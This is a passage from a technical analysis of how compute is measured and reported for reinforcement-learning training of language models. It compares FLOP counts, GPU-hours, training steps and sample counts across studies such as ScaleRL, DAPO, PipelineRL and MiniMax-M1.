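The 2NT for generation also assumes that the model generates one token at a time and caches its computation for earlier tokens. A diffusion language model produces a whole text at once and refines it over K passes. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) gives a total of 2ND(K + 3μM) for such models, where D is the length of the text, μ the number of updates on it and M the number of random samples behind each probability estimate. When K, μ and M are all 1, this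 equals the familiar 8ND. If K rises to 128 while μ and M stay at 1, generation is 98% of the total.

### Which tokens belong in T

So far T has meant only the tokens that the model generates, but the model also has to process the prompt. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for each generated token and 6 for each token of prompt and reply together. Including the prompt makes a large difference when prompts are long. In the example configuration in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, prompts have 1,024 tokens and replies 2,048. Generation processes each prompt only once for all its rollouts, but the scoring passes and the update process it again with every reply. The total is 17 operations per parameter for each reply token, compared with 12 if one ignores the prompts.

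Operations are harder still to count for tasks with many turns. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model as a customer-service agent and published the token counts for generation and training in *Divergent Paths*. The baseline run processed 2.49 billion tokens during generation and trained on 0.108 billion. Their formula assigns 2N FLOP to each token processed during generation and 6N to each token trained on, where N is the number of parameters. By that formula, the run took 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and generation accounted for 89% of it.

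Discarded rollouts explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 23-fold gap between the generation and training token counts. The run dropped only groups in which all 16 rollouts had received the same reward, and it kept between 8 and 20 of the 20 groups in each batch. The rest of the gap is probably due to repeated reading. The generation count includes text that the model reads, and in a conversation the system usually resubmits the whole exchange at every turn. If the software stored its earlier work on that text, as much generation software does, the chips never repeated the arithmetic and the published total is too high, possibly by a large factor. The token counts alone don't show whether the software did this.

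### One run under three conventions

Suppose a run trains a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over 50,000 problems, about the size of the dataset in the Qwen2.5 study. It generates eight rollouts per problem, each 1,000 tokens long, for a total of 4 × 10^8 tokens. That length is within the range Tan and colleagues observed. The prompts are short enough to ignore, and the run trains on every rollout once.

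| Convention | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 6NT | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| Updates and generation | 8NT | 2.2 × 10^19 |
| Everything, including a reference model and recalculated old probabilities | 12NT | 3.4 × 10^19 |

All three rows describe the same run, and the last figure is twice the first. A script checks the answers here, so scoring them takes almost no arithmetic. If a judge model with 70 billion parameters read each rollout instead, it would add 2 × 70 billion × 4 × 10^8, or 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The total would then be 9.0 × 10^19, more than five times the updates-only figure, and most of it would come from the judge, which the run doesn't train.

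Sometimes only the company that made the auxiliary model can do this calculation. In the customer-service runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the customer, and the count omits its operations. Gill and colleagues also used an OpenAI model of undisclosed size to turn text into numerical summaries, in a method for stopping hopeless or already successful rollouts early. They calculated the method's savings twice, assuming first that the OpenAI model used no compute and then that it was as large as the model being trained. The results differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, so the undisclosed size made little difference in this case.

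### Other choices that change the count

Every Qwen2.5 model in the study is dense, so the only ambiguity in the parameter count N is whether to include the embedding. For a mixture-of-experts model, N must count only the active parameters. Tan and colleagues also tested Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models without training them. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, solved 52.8% of the held-out problems, while a dense model with 32 billion solved 41.2%. The two have similar total parameter counts, but the mixture-of-experts model uses about a tenth as many operations per token.

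Counting only the parameters that training changes can also give the wrong figure. *Reuse your FLOPs* defines N as the number of trainable parameters, which works when a run trains all of them. Gill and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, so the same definition would leave out almost all of their FLOP. Their formula uses the full 8.19 billion parameters, which is right for generation but too high for the update. Frozen parameters don't need the half of the backward pass that works out how to adjust them, so the update takes about 4NT instead of 6NT.

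**Attention at long context.** The formulas above omit attention, which adds about 2 × layers × width × length operations per token in a forward pass. Width is the number of values the model uses to represent a token, and length is the number of tokens in the text. Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model has 28 layers and a width of 3,584. At 1,000 tokens, attention adds about 1% to the 14 billion operations per token that the parameters require. At 32,000 tokens, it adds 46%. Gill and colleagues note that agent rollouts often have 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. At 100,000 tokens, a formula without attention would leave out more than half of this model's operations.

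**Multiply-adds.** A paper that counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation reports 4NT instead of 8NT. The factor of two cancels in comparisons within the paper, but anyone who uses its total and a chip's advertised speed to calculate utilisation gets half the true figure.

**Recomputed activations.** Recalculating all intermediate results to save memory raises an update from 6NT operations to 8NT. *Planner-R1* had this setting switched on, and its count names only a forward and a backward pass. This is the usual convention, since recomputation depends on how much memory the chips have and contributes nothing new to the model. In the worked example, including it would raise the middle row from 2.2 to 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP. (The EU has its own rules on which operations count.)

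An operation count doesn't distinguish between FP8 and BF16 arithmetic, and a single run may use both. *BatchGen* switches to FP8 partway through generation, for the last long rollouts of a batch, which shortens generation by 5% to 10% without changing the operation count. A careful report would list operations separately for each precision, but none of these papers does.

### Operations as a unit

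The main argument for counting operations is that the total depends on the training method, not the machines. The same run has the same count on old chips and new ones. The count doesn't change when a cluster crashes or when better scheduling halves the GPU-hours, as it did in the small software-repair run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which asked how to divide a budget between pre-training and RL, counted operations because elapsed time also depends on how well the software suits each stage, which would have obscured the comparison. Outsiders can also calculate the count if a paper gives the model size and the number of tokens.

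Operations can also be added up across different training stages. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, compared the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL with newer methods that blend the two. Counting training steps would not give a fair comparison, because a fine-tuning step generates no text and takes far less computation than an RL step. Fine-tuning plus 50 steps of RL took 3.63 × 10^19 FLOP, while two of the blended methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, took 6.65 × 10^19 and 8.76 × 10^19. The usual sequence also scored higher on the mathematics tests.

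The same property can reverse a ranking. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 64 rollouts per prompt with 5. Using 64 was better per training step because each prompt yielded more information, but 5 was more efficient per operation early on, and 64 caught up only later. Neither unit shows which setting would finish first on a given cluster. Chips that generate rollouts often have spare capacity, so 64 rollouts can take much less than 13 times as long as 5, and a ranking by hours could fall between the other two.

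Operation counts leave out memory traffic, communication between chips and idle time, and RL has a lot of all three. In the basic count, generation is a quarter of the operations, but when *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed the first 20 steps of a run with Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model, generation took 64% of the time on average. In one batch, 99% of the rollouts were complete after 30 seconds, but the last few took 88 seconds. That wait adds little to the operation count because very little arithmetic happens during it.

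Savings in operations are therefore a poor guide to savings in hours. Gill and colleagues cut the operations of their training runs by up to 47.3% by stopping rollouts early. The percentage of time saved could be larger if everything else was waiting for the stopped rollouts, or close to zero if the longest rollouts still ran to the end.

For small models, the FLOP count can be far lower than the GPU-hours suggest. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that 2,000 RL steps on a 50-million-parameter chess model took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. Each step had 256 prompts with eight rollouts. Even if every rollout had run to the limit of 3,072 tokens, the paper's formula of 10NT gives 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP. At peak throughput, the chips could have done 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP in the same time, so utilisation was about 1% at most, or 2% with attention included.

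## Reporting in GPU-hours: the ScaleRL study

GPU-hours include the waiting time that operation counts leave out. Khatri and colleagues, from Meta and five other institutions, studied how RL results improve with more compute, which they measured in GPU-hours. They released the study in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. Their experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including one run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

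### Design

Most of the experiments trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held 1,000 problems out of the training data and had the model attempt each of them 16 times every 100 steps. They measured performance by the pass rate, the average share of correct answers. A typical run used 80 chips, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to train the model. A standard step had 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts, of up to 14,336 tokens each.

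The study had three rounds. In the first, the team varied one design choice at a time, usually for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Some choices made a large difference. Calculating the model's output layer with 32-bit numbers, for instance, raised the pass rate at which training levelled off from 0.52 to 0.61. The team then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it with seven more runs, each reversing one choice. Each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, for a total of 112,000. (One passage in the appendix gives 1,600 hours per run, which is evidently a slip.) In the last round, the team trained for longer, with larger batches, longer rollouts or a larger model. This round included the 100,000-hour run, which accounts for at most a quarter of the study's total GPU-hours.

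### The curve

Khatri and colleagues describe each run with an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of GPU-hours used so far, R is the pass rate at that point, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the pass rate has risen halfway from R0 to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. The team calls A "asymptotic performance" and treats B and C_mid as measures of "compute efficiency".

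| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 768 rollouts per step | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch size of 2,048 (the 100,000-hour run) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Separating the ceiling from the speed is useful because short experiments can favour the wrong method. By these fits, the standard run had made 97% of its eventual gain after 16,000 GPU-hours, while the larger-batch run had made only 66%. Someone who stopped both runs there would have chosen the smaller batch, which has the lower ceiling.

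Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) describes the curves as most useful for such choices between methods, and as less fundamental than pre-training scaling laws. It also notes that the study leaves open how the curves depend on the training data and how to choose a base model.

### How well the first half predicted the rest

For the long run, the team fitted the curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. This fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, while a fit to the entire run gave 0.655, with B falling from 1.70 to 1.56. To see how much such estimates vary by chance, the team had repeated the standard run three times and found that the ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way. They adopted 0.02 as the margin of error, which is twice the difference between the two ceilings for the long run.

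The test was not very demanding, however. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run therefore had to add less than 5% of the total gain, or at most 3 percentage points of pass rate, so a forecast of almost no change would have been nearly as accurate. The Scout run was somewhat harder to predict, because the team used only its first 16,000 hours to forecast the result at 45,000, and the curve still had to rise from 90% to 98% of the gain. The later measurements followed that forecast closely too.

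The estimated ceiling depended on the shape of the fitted curve. A power law, the usual choice in pre-training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same part of the long run, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

### Idle time and "compute efficiency"

A method can do well on a GPU-hour axis because the model learns more from each rollout or because the system produces rollouts faster. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, write this as a product:

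reward gained per second = reward gained per sample × samples per second

In conventional RL, all the chips generate a batch of rollouts and then all of them train on it, so training can't start until the longest rollouts finish. PipelineRL, developed mainly at the software company ServiceNow, uses separate chips for generation and training. The generating chips start a new rollout whenever one finishes and load updated parameters in the middle of rollouts instead of waiting for the batch to end.

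Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 128 H100 chips. It reached the same reward in about half the time of the fastest stable conventional setup. Against the number of samples, though, its learning curve was indistinguishable from those of conventional runs that made 8 or 16 updates per batch. An axis in samples, or in operations, would have shown a tie. (The conventional times are partly estimates. The team imitated conventional RL with its own software on fewer chips and corrected for the difference.)

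In their calculation for a similar cluster, 44 generating chips with 192 rollouts in progress on each produce 92% as many tokens per second as all 128 chips do in the conventional arrangement. That implies utilisation of 38% for the 44 chips and 14% for the 128, and it leaves 84 chips free to train at the same time. Overall throughput rises by a factor of 1.57. Interconnects puts the improvement over standard implementations at more than fourfold. For the same reason, GPU-hours depend on the size of the cluster. If a batch is too small to keep the chips busy, doubling their number barely shortens generation and nearly doubles the GPU-hours it uses.

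Khatri and colleagues compared PipelineRL with PPO-off-policy, in which the generating chips complete a whole batch before the training chips work through it in several updates. The ceilings were similar, but PipelineRL had a substantially higher B, so it approached its ceiling in fewer hours. In the main text, they attribute this to less idle time. In an appendix, they instead attribute it to PipelineRL training on fresher rollouts, which they say also raises the ceiling. Their conference slides list PipelineRL under training efficiency, not among the choices that raise the ceiling.

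The formula for the curve suggests that idle time can't be the whole explanation. Halving the hours needed for every stage of training halves C_mid but leaves B unchanged. A higher B requires something more, such as savings that grow as rollouts get longer, or better learning from each rollout. The comparison reports A and B but not C_mid, where a constant saving would appear, so readers can't tell how much of PipelineRL's advantage would remain if compute were measured in operations instead of GPU-hours.

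Software details can also affect such rankings. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards problems on which every rollout got the same score and draws new ones until the batch is full. In Meta's software, each generating chip had a fixed share of the problems, so the other chips would have sat idle while one replaced many of its problems. Khatri and colleagues avoided this by starting with a larger batch of 1,280 rollouts and not refilling it. Under the original procedure, DAPO would have looked less efficient in GPU-hours because of how this software assigned work.

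The ScaleRL study does not report idle times, but Chen and colleagues measured how long the training chips waited for rollouts in four large runs. Multiplying the fraction of time these chips waited by their share of the cluster gives the share of all GPU-hours spent waiting.

| Model | Training + generating chips | Time training chips waited | Share of all GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 + 192 | 30% | 8% |
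| GLM-5 | 128 + 128 | 74% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32 to 48 + 24 | 30% to 60% | 17% to 40% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, different software | 32 + 64 | 60% | 20% |

These shares exclude any underuse of the generating chips. In the GLM-5 run, much of the waiting came from problems that were too easy and dropped out of the update. Using harder problems could have cut the GPU-hours per update without changing the chips or the learning algorithm.

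A GPU-hour axis is still a reasonable choice for this study. Nearly all its runs used the same type of chip and the same software, and a team with a fixed cluster wants to know which recipe gets the best result from it. The GPU-hour figures are harder to interpret outside that setting.

### 100,000 hours on two different chips

R1-Zero's RL took 101,000 GPU-hours, almost exactly as many as the long ScaleRL run. But DeepSeek used H800 chips, while the ScaleRL run used GB200s, which are much faster.

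The GB200's dense BF16 peak is 2.5 PFLOP/s, which SemiAnalysis also lists. The H800 has the same peak as the H100, 989 TFLOP/s, since *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* mentions reductions only in 64-bit arithmetic and in the connections between chips.

The GB200 is therefore about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at its peak. Mixing dense and sparse figures can give very different ratios. Nvidia lists 10 PFLOP/s for a GB200 "superchip", a sparse figure that covers two GPUs, and dividing it by the H100's dense peak gives 10. Dividing the GB200's dense peak by the sparse 1,979 TFLOP/s on Nvidia's H100 data sheet gives 1.3. Generation speed often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory. The GB200 reads 8 terabytes per second and the H100 reads 3.35, a similar ratio of 2.4.

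At peak throughput, 100,000 GB200 hours would amount to 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and R1-Zero's GPU-hours to 3.6 × 10^23. Both runs used far fewer FLOP than these maximums.

### How much arithmetic the long run did

The basic count of 8NT suits ScaleRL well because there are no scoring passes to add. The recipe has no reference model, and it takes the old token probabilities from the generating software. N is 8 billion, and the run had 7,400 steps (3.5 times as many as ProRL, an earlier study). T depends on the number and length of the rollouts.

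Khatri and colleagues do not clearly state the number of rollouts per step in the long run. The parameters they give for that run match the row labelled 2,048 in their table of fits, and the main text calls this a batch of "2048 prompts". With 16 rollouts per prompt, that would be 32,768 rollouts per step. But elsewhere the paper's batch sizes count rollouts, and its introduction describes the larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size, which roughly fits 2,048 against the standard 768.

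The GPU-hours also make it much more likely that 2,048 is the number of rollouts per step than the number of prompts. The long run took 13.5 GPU-hours per step, about nine times as many as an early step of a standard run. Each step had 2.7 times as many rollouts as a standard one if 2,048 counts rollouts, and 43 times as many if it counts prompts. Rollouts were longer with the larger batch, which can help explain an increase in GPU-hours of more than 2.7 times, but hardly one so far below 43 times. At 2,048 rollouts per step, the total would be 15.2 million rollouts.

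The paper gives the maximum length of a rollout but not the average. If every rollout had reached the limit of 14,336 tokens, the run would have taken 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. But the system rarely cut off more than 7% of rollouts, so the average must have been lower. An average of a quarter of the limit would give 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Assumption | FLOP | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 rollouts per step, average length a quarter of the limit | 3.5 × 10^21 | 0.4% |
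| 2,048 rollouts per step, all at the limit | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.5% |
| 2,048 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, all at the limit | 2.2 × 10^23 | 25% |
| Standard batch of 768 rollouts, all at the limit | 5.2 × 10^21 | 0.6% |

The last row shows the total a reader would get by assuming that the long run used the standard batch. Including attention and the prompts would raise all these totals somewhat, while dropping problems with identical scores would lower them.

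On the more likely reading, then, the run used roughly 0.4% to 1.5% of the arithmetic its chips could have done. Part of the reason is how the chips were divided between generation and training. Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations in 8NT, but it occupied four-fifths of the chips in the team's standard arrangement. This can't explain the whole gap, because even the training chips would have reached no more than 6% of their peak if the run divided its chips the same way. They may have waited for rollouts, as in the runs that Chen and colleagues measured, or worked inefficiently. Nobody outside the team can tell which without a utilisation figure or a record of idle time.

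The same estimates allow a fuller comparison with R1-Zero:

| | R1-Zero | Long ScaleRL run |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 101,000 (H800) | 100,000 (GB200) |
| FLOP possible at BF16 peak | 3.6 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^23 |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 8 billion |
| Rollouts | 5.3 million | 15.2 million |
| Estimated FLOP | 0.6 to 3.2 × 10^22 | 0.3 to 1.4 × 10^22 |

The ScaleRL run had 2.5 times the computing capacity and produced nearly three times as many rollouts, but it probably used fewer operations because its model was much smaller. The ranges for the number of operations overlap, so it may have used more.

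Even within the study, converting GPU-hours to operations can change comparisons between different models. Khatri and colleagues report that Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of that model's RL compute, measured in GPU-hours. But Scout has about twice as many active parameters, and its run performed more operations per GPU-hour. If Scout used the standard batch and rollouts of similar length, a sixth of the GPU-hours corresponds to about a quarter of the operations.

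The shares of GPU-hours and FLOP differ more for the supervised fine-tuning before RL. Fine-tuning covered 32 billion tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model. On the H100 chips the team used for this stage, that would be around 1,100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, or 1% of the hours in the long RL run. Measured in FLOP, fine-tuning was between 11% and 44% of the RL, on the likelier reading of the batch size.

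## Reporting in steps and samples: ProRL, DAPO and MiniMax-M1

Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, but they described their longest run in training steps, saying that its 7,400 steps made it "3.5× larger than ProRL". ProRL is a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for an unusually long time. RL papers often plot their results against steps, which the training software counts anyway, and two well-known efficiency claims from 2025 are stated in steps. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported beating an earlier DeepSeek result on the same base model with half the training steps. Three months later, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, presented a method called CISPO that matched DAPO with half as many steps.

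The report also calls this "a 2x speedup", and MiniMax wrote in its announcement of the model that CISPO converges twice as fast. Halving the number of steps halves the training time only if a step takes equally long with both methods, and the published comparison is plotted against steps rather than hours.

### What the papers report

The table compares these three runs with two others. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon v3.3, a model for Indian languages with 3.3 billion active parameters. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to recover from unsafe reasoning. The ProRL column follows Khatri and colleagues' description. "Not reported" refers to the DAPO and MiniMax-M1 papers, and a dash means the comparison uses no figure for that field.

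| | ProRL | DAPO | MiniMax-M1 | Evon v3.3 | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | – | 128 H20 (project page only) | 512 H800 | H200 | 8 H100 |
| GPU-hours | 16,000 | not reported | 258,000 (from "three weeks") | 763 | about 150 |
| Steps | about 2,000 | chart only | chart only | 40 | about 141 (from three passes) |
| Prompts per step | "batch size" 64 | 512 | not reported | – | 64 |
| Rollouts per prompt | – | 16 | not reported | 16 | 16 |
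| Length limit in tokens | – | 20,480 | 40,000, later 80,000 | – | 8,192 |
| Discarded rollouts | – | not reported | not reported | 35% to 49% of some groups, in an unreleased branch | – |
| Cost | – | not reported | $534,700 | – | – |

In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues described each batch exactly and released their code and data, because they suspected DeepSeek of leaving out details that others needed to reproduce R1. They did not report how long the training took, and the chips are named only on ByteDance Seed's project page for DAPO. MiniMax reported the chips, the training time in weeks and the cost in dollars for MiniMax-M1, but not how many prompts or rollouts went into a step.

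verl's *Recipe* (2025), the training framework's documentation, describes a reproduction of DAPO that scored 52% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 50% in the original. Both runs used 128 chips, but the reproduction used H800s, which do arithmetic much faster than the original's H20s. Its GPU-hours would therefore be a poor substitute for the figures missing from DAPO.

### What counts as a step

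A step of RL can mean one batch of rollouts or one update of the parameters. In DAPO, each batch is used for 16 updates. The system generates 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 in total, and trains on them in "mini-batches" of 512. The mini-batch size must count rollouts rather than prompts, since 8,192 divided by 16 is 512. The paper uses both kinds of step. Its learning rate warms up over 20 "rollout steps", which would be 320 updates, while its main chart shows "gradient update steps". Mistaking one for the other changes the estimated number of rollouts by a factor of 16.

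Even steps defined the same way can take very different amounts of GPU time. *PriFT* (2026) ran 100 steps in about seven hours on four H200s. *RLPE* (2026), which trains a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for other models, ran 50 steps in 9 to 14 hours on five B200s, depending on the tasks. Two of the five GPUs only ran the model whose answers determined the rewards, so 40% of the GPU-hours went to a model that the run didn't train.

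| Run | GPU-hours | Steps | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriFT | 28 | 100 | 0.3 |
| RLPE | 45 to 70 | 50 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Self-ReSET | 150 | 141 | 1.1 |
| ProRL | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 10,400 | 10 |
| Long ScaleRL run | 100,000 | 7,400 | 14 |
| Evon v3.3 | 763 | 40 | 19 |

The last column varies by a factor of nearly 70, though it is only a rough guide because the chips differ. Evon's run has the fewest steps in the table and the most GPU-hours per step.

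*Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits each run by time instead of steps. Runs stop after 40 hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, or 20 hours for one with 4 billion. The number of steps therefore depends on how fast the software is, and a method with faster steps gets more of them. The paper reports about 80,000 H200 GPU-hours for all its experiments, which would occupy its whole cluster of 96 chips for about five weeks. A single 40-hour run could have used at most 3,840 GPU-hours.

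### Four things called a sample

The word "sample" can mean a prompt, a rollout or a token, and papers also measure data in passes over the dataset, called epochs. DAPO's dataset has about 17,000 prompts, so one pass over it, with no prompts dropped, comes to:

| Unit | Amount in one pass |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 17,000 |
| Rollouts, at 16 per prompt | 272,000 |
| Tokens, if every rollout reached the limit | 5.6 billion |
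| Batches of 512 prompts | 33 |
| Parameter updates | about 530 |

"Sample-efficient" could mean that a method needs fewer of any of these. "Batch size" is just as ambiguous, as in the long ScaleRL run. The length of a pass can also change, because some methods shrink the dataset during training. The ScaleRL recipe permanently removes any prompt that the model has solved in at least 90% of its attempts, so later passes are shorter than the first.

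Training runs that use the same number of prompts can still differ in rollouts and operations, as *PriFT* shows. It trained two models for 100 steps each, with 128 prompts per step, and reports seven hours for each run, so the runs also match in GPU-hours. The model with 8 billion parameters made 16 rollouts per prompt, or at least 204,800 in total, and the one with 1.5 billion made 32, or at least 409,600. If the rollouts were equally long, the larger model's run still took nearly three times as many operations.

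### Growing rollouts

Rollout length often changes during a run, so the number of tokens per step can change even when the batch size stays the same. Suppose two runs each have 1,000 batches of 8,192 rollouts, the batch size used in DAPO. In the first, rollouts average 1,000 tokens throughout, for a total of 8.2 billion. In the second, the average rises steadily from 1,000 to 19,000 tokens, still within DAPO's limit. The mean over the run is 10,000, and the total is 82 billion. Papers describing the two runs could truthfully report the same number of steps, prompts and rollouts, despite a tenfold difference in tokens. The difference in operations would be even larger, because attention takes more operations per token as rollouts get longer.

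Growth on this scale is realistic. MiniMax first trained M1 with an output limit of 40,000 tokens, then raised it in five stages to 80,000. One signal for moving to the next stage was that the longest 1% of outputs were approaching the current limit. By the end, M1's average answer on AIME and on a programming benchmark exceeded 20,000 tokens.

The length limit gives only an upper bound on the number of tokens. M1's training stopped a rollout once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself. DAPO lowered the reward for answers longer than 16,384 tokens, which encouraged the model to finish well before the limit.

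### Dynamic sampling

Yu and colleagues found that the share of prompts with only correct rollouts kept rising during training. Such prompts drop out of a GRPO update, so fewer and fewer in each batch contributed to it. Their remedy, dynamic sampling, has four steps:

1. Draw prompts and generate 16 rollouts for each.
2. Drop every prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong.
3. Put the remaining prompts in a buffer, and go back to the first step if it holds fewer than 512.
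4. Train on the full buffer.

Every update then uses a full batch of informative prompts, but the batch size no longer measures how much the system generated. If the system drops a share d of the prompts, it must generate 1 / (1 − d) times the nominal amount to fill the batch. If it drops 60%, that is 2.5 times as much. Filling a batch of 512 prompts then takes 1,280 prompts and, at 16 rollouts per prompt, 20,480 rollouts instead of 8,192.

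The actual multiple can be higher because the software generates responses in rounds. The example settings in verl's recipe use 1,536 prompts per round, three times the batch size, and the software discards any surplus once the batch is full. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* uses the same factor of three.

| Share of prompts dropped | Minimum generation | Generation with verl's settings |
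|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 × | 3 × |
| 50% | 2 × | 3 × |
| 60% | 2.5 × | 3 × |
| 70% | 3.3 × | 6 × |
| 90% | 10 × | 12 × |

At 70%, a single round leaves about 461 prompts, just short of 512, so the system has to run a second. The default limit in these examples is ten rounds, or 30 times the nominal amount.

Yu and colleagues argue that the extra generation need not slow training. If the system has to wait for its longest rollouts anyway, it can run extra ones on chips that would otherwise be nearly idle. In their test, the run with dynamic sampling reached the same score sooner because it needed fewer steps. This is a good argument about hours, at least when one round of generation is enough, because a second round means waiting for another set of long rollouts. It does not apply to tokens or operations, which increase with every dropped prompt.

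The benefit of dynamic sampling is also uncertain. Adding it after the paper's other changes raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, but in verl's reproductions on H800s, the score was 52 with it and 50 without.

The DAPO paper charts the share of prompts that the model always solved, but does not state how many prompts the filter dropped. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* gives a figure for dropped prompts in an experimental branch. Like the training in the DAPO and MiniMax papers, part of that branch's training used tasks with automatic right-or-wrong grading.

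The filter discarded 35% to 49% of the groups on those tasks, so filling a batch from them alone would have taken 1.5 to 2 times the nominal generation. But they made up only 30% of the prompts. A judge model scored the responses to the other 70%, and because its finer scores almost never tie, all of those groups survived. Overall generation rose by about 12% to 17%, and the judge-scored share of the groups used in the update rose from 70% to roughly 80%.

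ScaleRL also drops uninformative prompts but does not replace them, so its batch size is the number of rollouts generated, whereas DAPO's is the number trained on. In both, more rollouts are generated than trained on.

### ScaleRL and ProRL in two units

Khatri and colleagues report that ProRL ran for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Their own run of 7,400 steps was 3.7 times as long, close to the 3.5 they give. In GPU-hours the ratio is 6.3 (100,000 to 16,000), and elsewhere in the paper they call their compute budget six times larger than ProRL's.

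The two ratios differ because an average ScaleRL step took 13.5 GPU-hours and an average ProRL step took 8. That gap is surprisingly small. ScaleRL's model had more than five times as many parameters, and each of its steps probably covered 2,048 rollouts. Khatri and colleagues give ProRL's batch size as 64 without specifying the unit. If it means 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, the comparison looks like this:

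| Unit | Long ScaleRL run | ProRL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 7,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| GPU-hours | 100,000 | 16,000 | 6.3 |
| Rollouts | 15.2 million | 2.0 million | 7.4 |
| Operations, if rollouts were equally long | | | about 40 |

The last two rows are much less certain than the first two. Both ratios are 16 times higher if 64 counts rollouts, and lower if each ProRL step was a whole batch with several updates. Faster chips can explain part of the gap between 6.3 and 40, but different rollout lengths or better utilisation would have to explain the rest.

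### MiniMax-M1's chips, weeks and dollars

MiniMax's three figures are consistent. Running 512 chips for 21 days takes 258,048 GPU-hours, so $534,700 works out to $2.07 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek assumed $2 for the same chip, and at that rate $534,700 would cover 21.8 days. "Three weeks" is a rounded figure, and a run of 20 to 22 days implies a price between $1.98 and $2.18.

The $534,700 covers what MiniMax calls the full RL training. It seems to include both released versions of M1, because the one with the 40,000-token limit is an intermediate stage of the other. It excludes the earlier stages, in which MiniMax trained its existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters, so the additional pre-training alone took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The RL chips could have done at most 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP in three weeks at their BF16 peak,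 so the RL training used less than half as much compute as the additional pre-training, and probably far less.

### Which conversions are possible

Converting a chip count to GPU-hours requires only the training duration, and converting GPU-hours to dollars requires only a price. M1's duration is uncertain by about 5% either way, while prices between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour would put its cost between $390,000 and $770,000. DAPO does not report a duration, so neither conversion is possible.

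Converting MiniMax-M1's GPU-hours to FLOP requires a utilisation figure, which the paper does not report. Denain and Wu's utilisation range for RL, 1% to 10%, gives between 9 × 10^21 and 9 × 10^22 FLOP. At 8 operations per active parameter per token, this tenfold range corresponds to 25 to 250 billion tokens.

Converting M1's training steps to rollouts is impossible without the number of prompts per step and rollouts per prompt. DAPO trained on 8,192 rollouts per batch, but the system may have generated three times as many or more.

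Converting rollouts to tokens requires the average response length, which the DAPO paper doesn't give as a number. The length limit shows only that each batch contained at most 168 million tokens. The paper plots average length over time, so a reader could estimate the actual token count from the chart.

Converting tokens to operations is the easiest conversion for models with published sizes. Each token usually takes 8 to 12 operations per parameter, depending on the scoring passes, plus attention.

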